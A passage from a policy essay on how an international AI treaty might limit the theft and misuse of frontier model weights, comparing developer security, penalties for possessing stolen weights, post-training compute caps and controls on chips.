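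Small experiments are also very hard to police. Scher cites an analysis that found about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, and he calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". The largest advances may need more compute, since Gundlach and colleagues found that most past progress depended on scale. But if a stolen model could do much of the research, a state would need fewer people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

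### Protecting the weights

Better security at the developers is the only one of these measures that could prevent the theft. It would also have little effect on ordinary users, who could go on using the models as before. Developers would have to spend money and accept some inconvenience, such as giving fewer employees access to the files.

A capped run adds little to a heavily trained model, which favours putting securing the weights ahead of capping post-training. A thief interested in cyber attacks, for example, gets nearly all the benefit from having the weights, and even a perfectly enforced post-training cap would hardly reduce it. A cap would make more difference in fields that developers have neglected. It also applies to open models, which security can't protect because anyone may download them.

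Security has to improve before weights are stolen, because later improvements can't recover a copied file. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights among the measures whose development must start early. Scher also doubts that companies can withstand attacks by well-resourced states, so developers would probably need government help.

Verification could increase the risk of model theft. Under the draft, the technical body may request copies of checkpoints from monitored runs, including the finished model. Each copy is another file to guard, held by an organisation that several governments would strongly want to infiltrate. Fingerprints of the kind Cankaya describes would be safer than copies where inspectors don't need to run the model.

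### Penalties for possession

A treaty could also ban states and companies from holding another developer's unpublished weights. The MIRI draft has no such rule, which seems surprising, since possession would be easier to prove than an excessive training run. An investigator who found the file could compare it with the developer's copy, without working out how many FLOP someone had used months earlier. Whistleblowers could report the theft without understanding the training. Unlike a training cap, the rule would also apply to a thief who only ran the model.

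The rule would pose little risk to lawful users if it covered only people who knew the weights were stolen. Without that condition, a company could break the law by unknowingly downloading a leaked model that someone had relabelled. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added controls on software for breaking into computers. This is the closest precedent Scher finds for international controls on a type of software.

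A treaty rule against stolen models would probably deter companies and individual employees much better than intelligence services. A government that ordered a theft won't prosecute itself. Other states could impose sanctions, but only if they learned of the theft and could prove it without exposing their own spies. A search could easily miss the stolen model, because its file fits on an external drive.

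### Controls on chips

A thief needs chips to use a stolen model, and needs many of them to run thousands of copies or have each one reason at length. Chip controls therefore limit the model's use as well as its further training. These controls also rely on a supply chain with few firms. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential chipmaking machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips from the factory would still work if the compute needed for a violation fell, at least until small secret factories became feasible.

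Lawful owners would face a substantial burden. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a declared facility, accept inspections and get approval before moving them. Scher and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because many companies already rent their chips remotely. That argument is fair for a company that uses a cloud provider, but weaker for a hospital or a small country that wants to keep its data on its own premises.

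Tracking new chips doesn't find the ones already sold, and a training run at the post-training cap needs so few chips that the existing stock could supply it for years. Chip controls are much better at stopping a state from running a stolen model at the scale of a large AI company than at stopping it from training one copy a little further.
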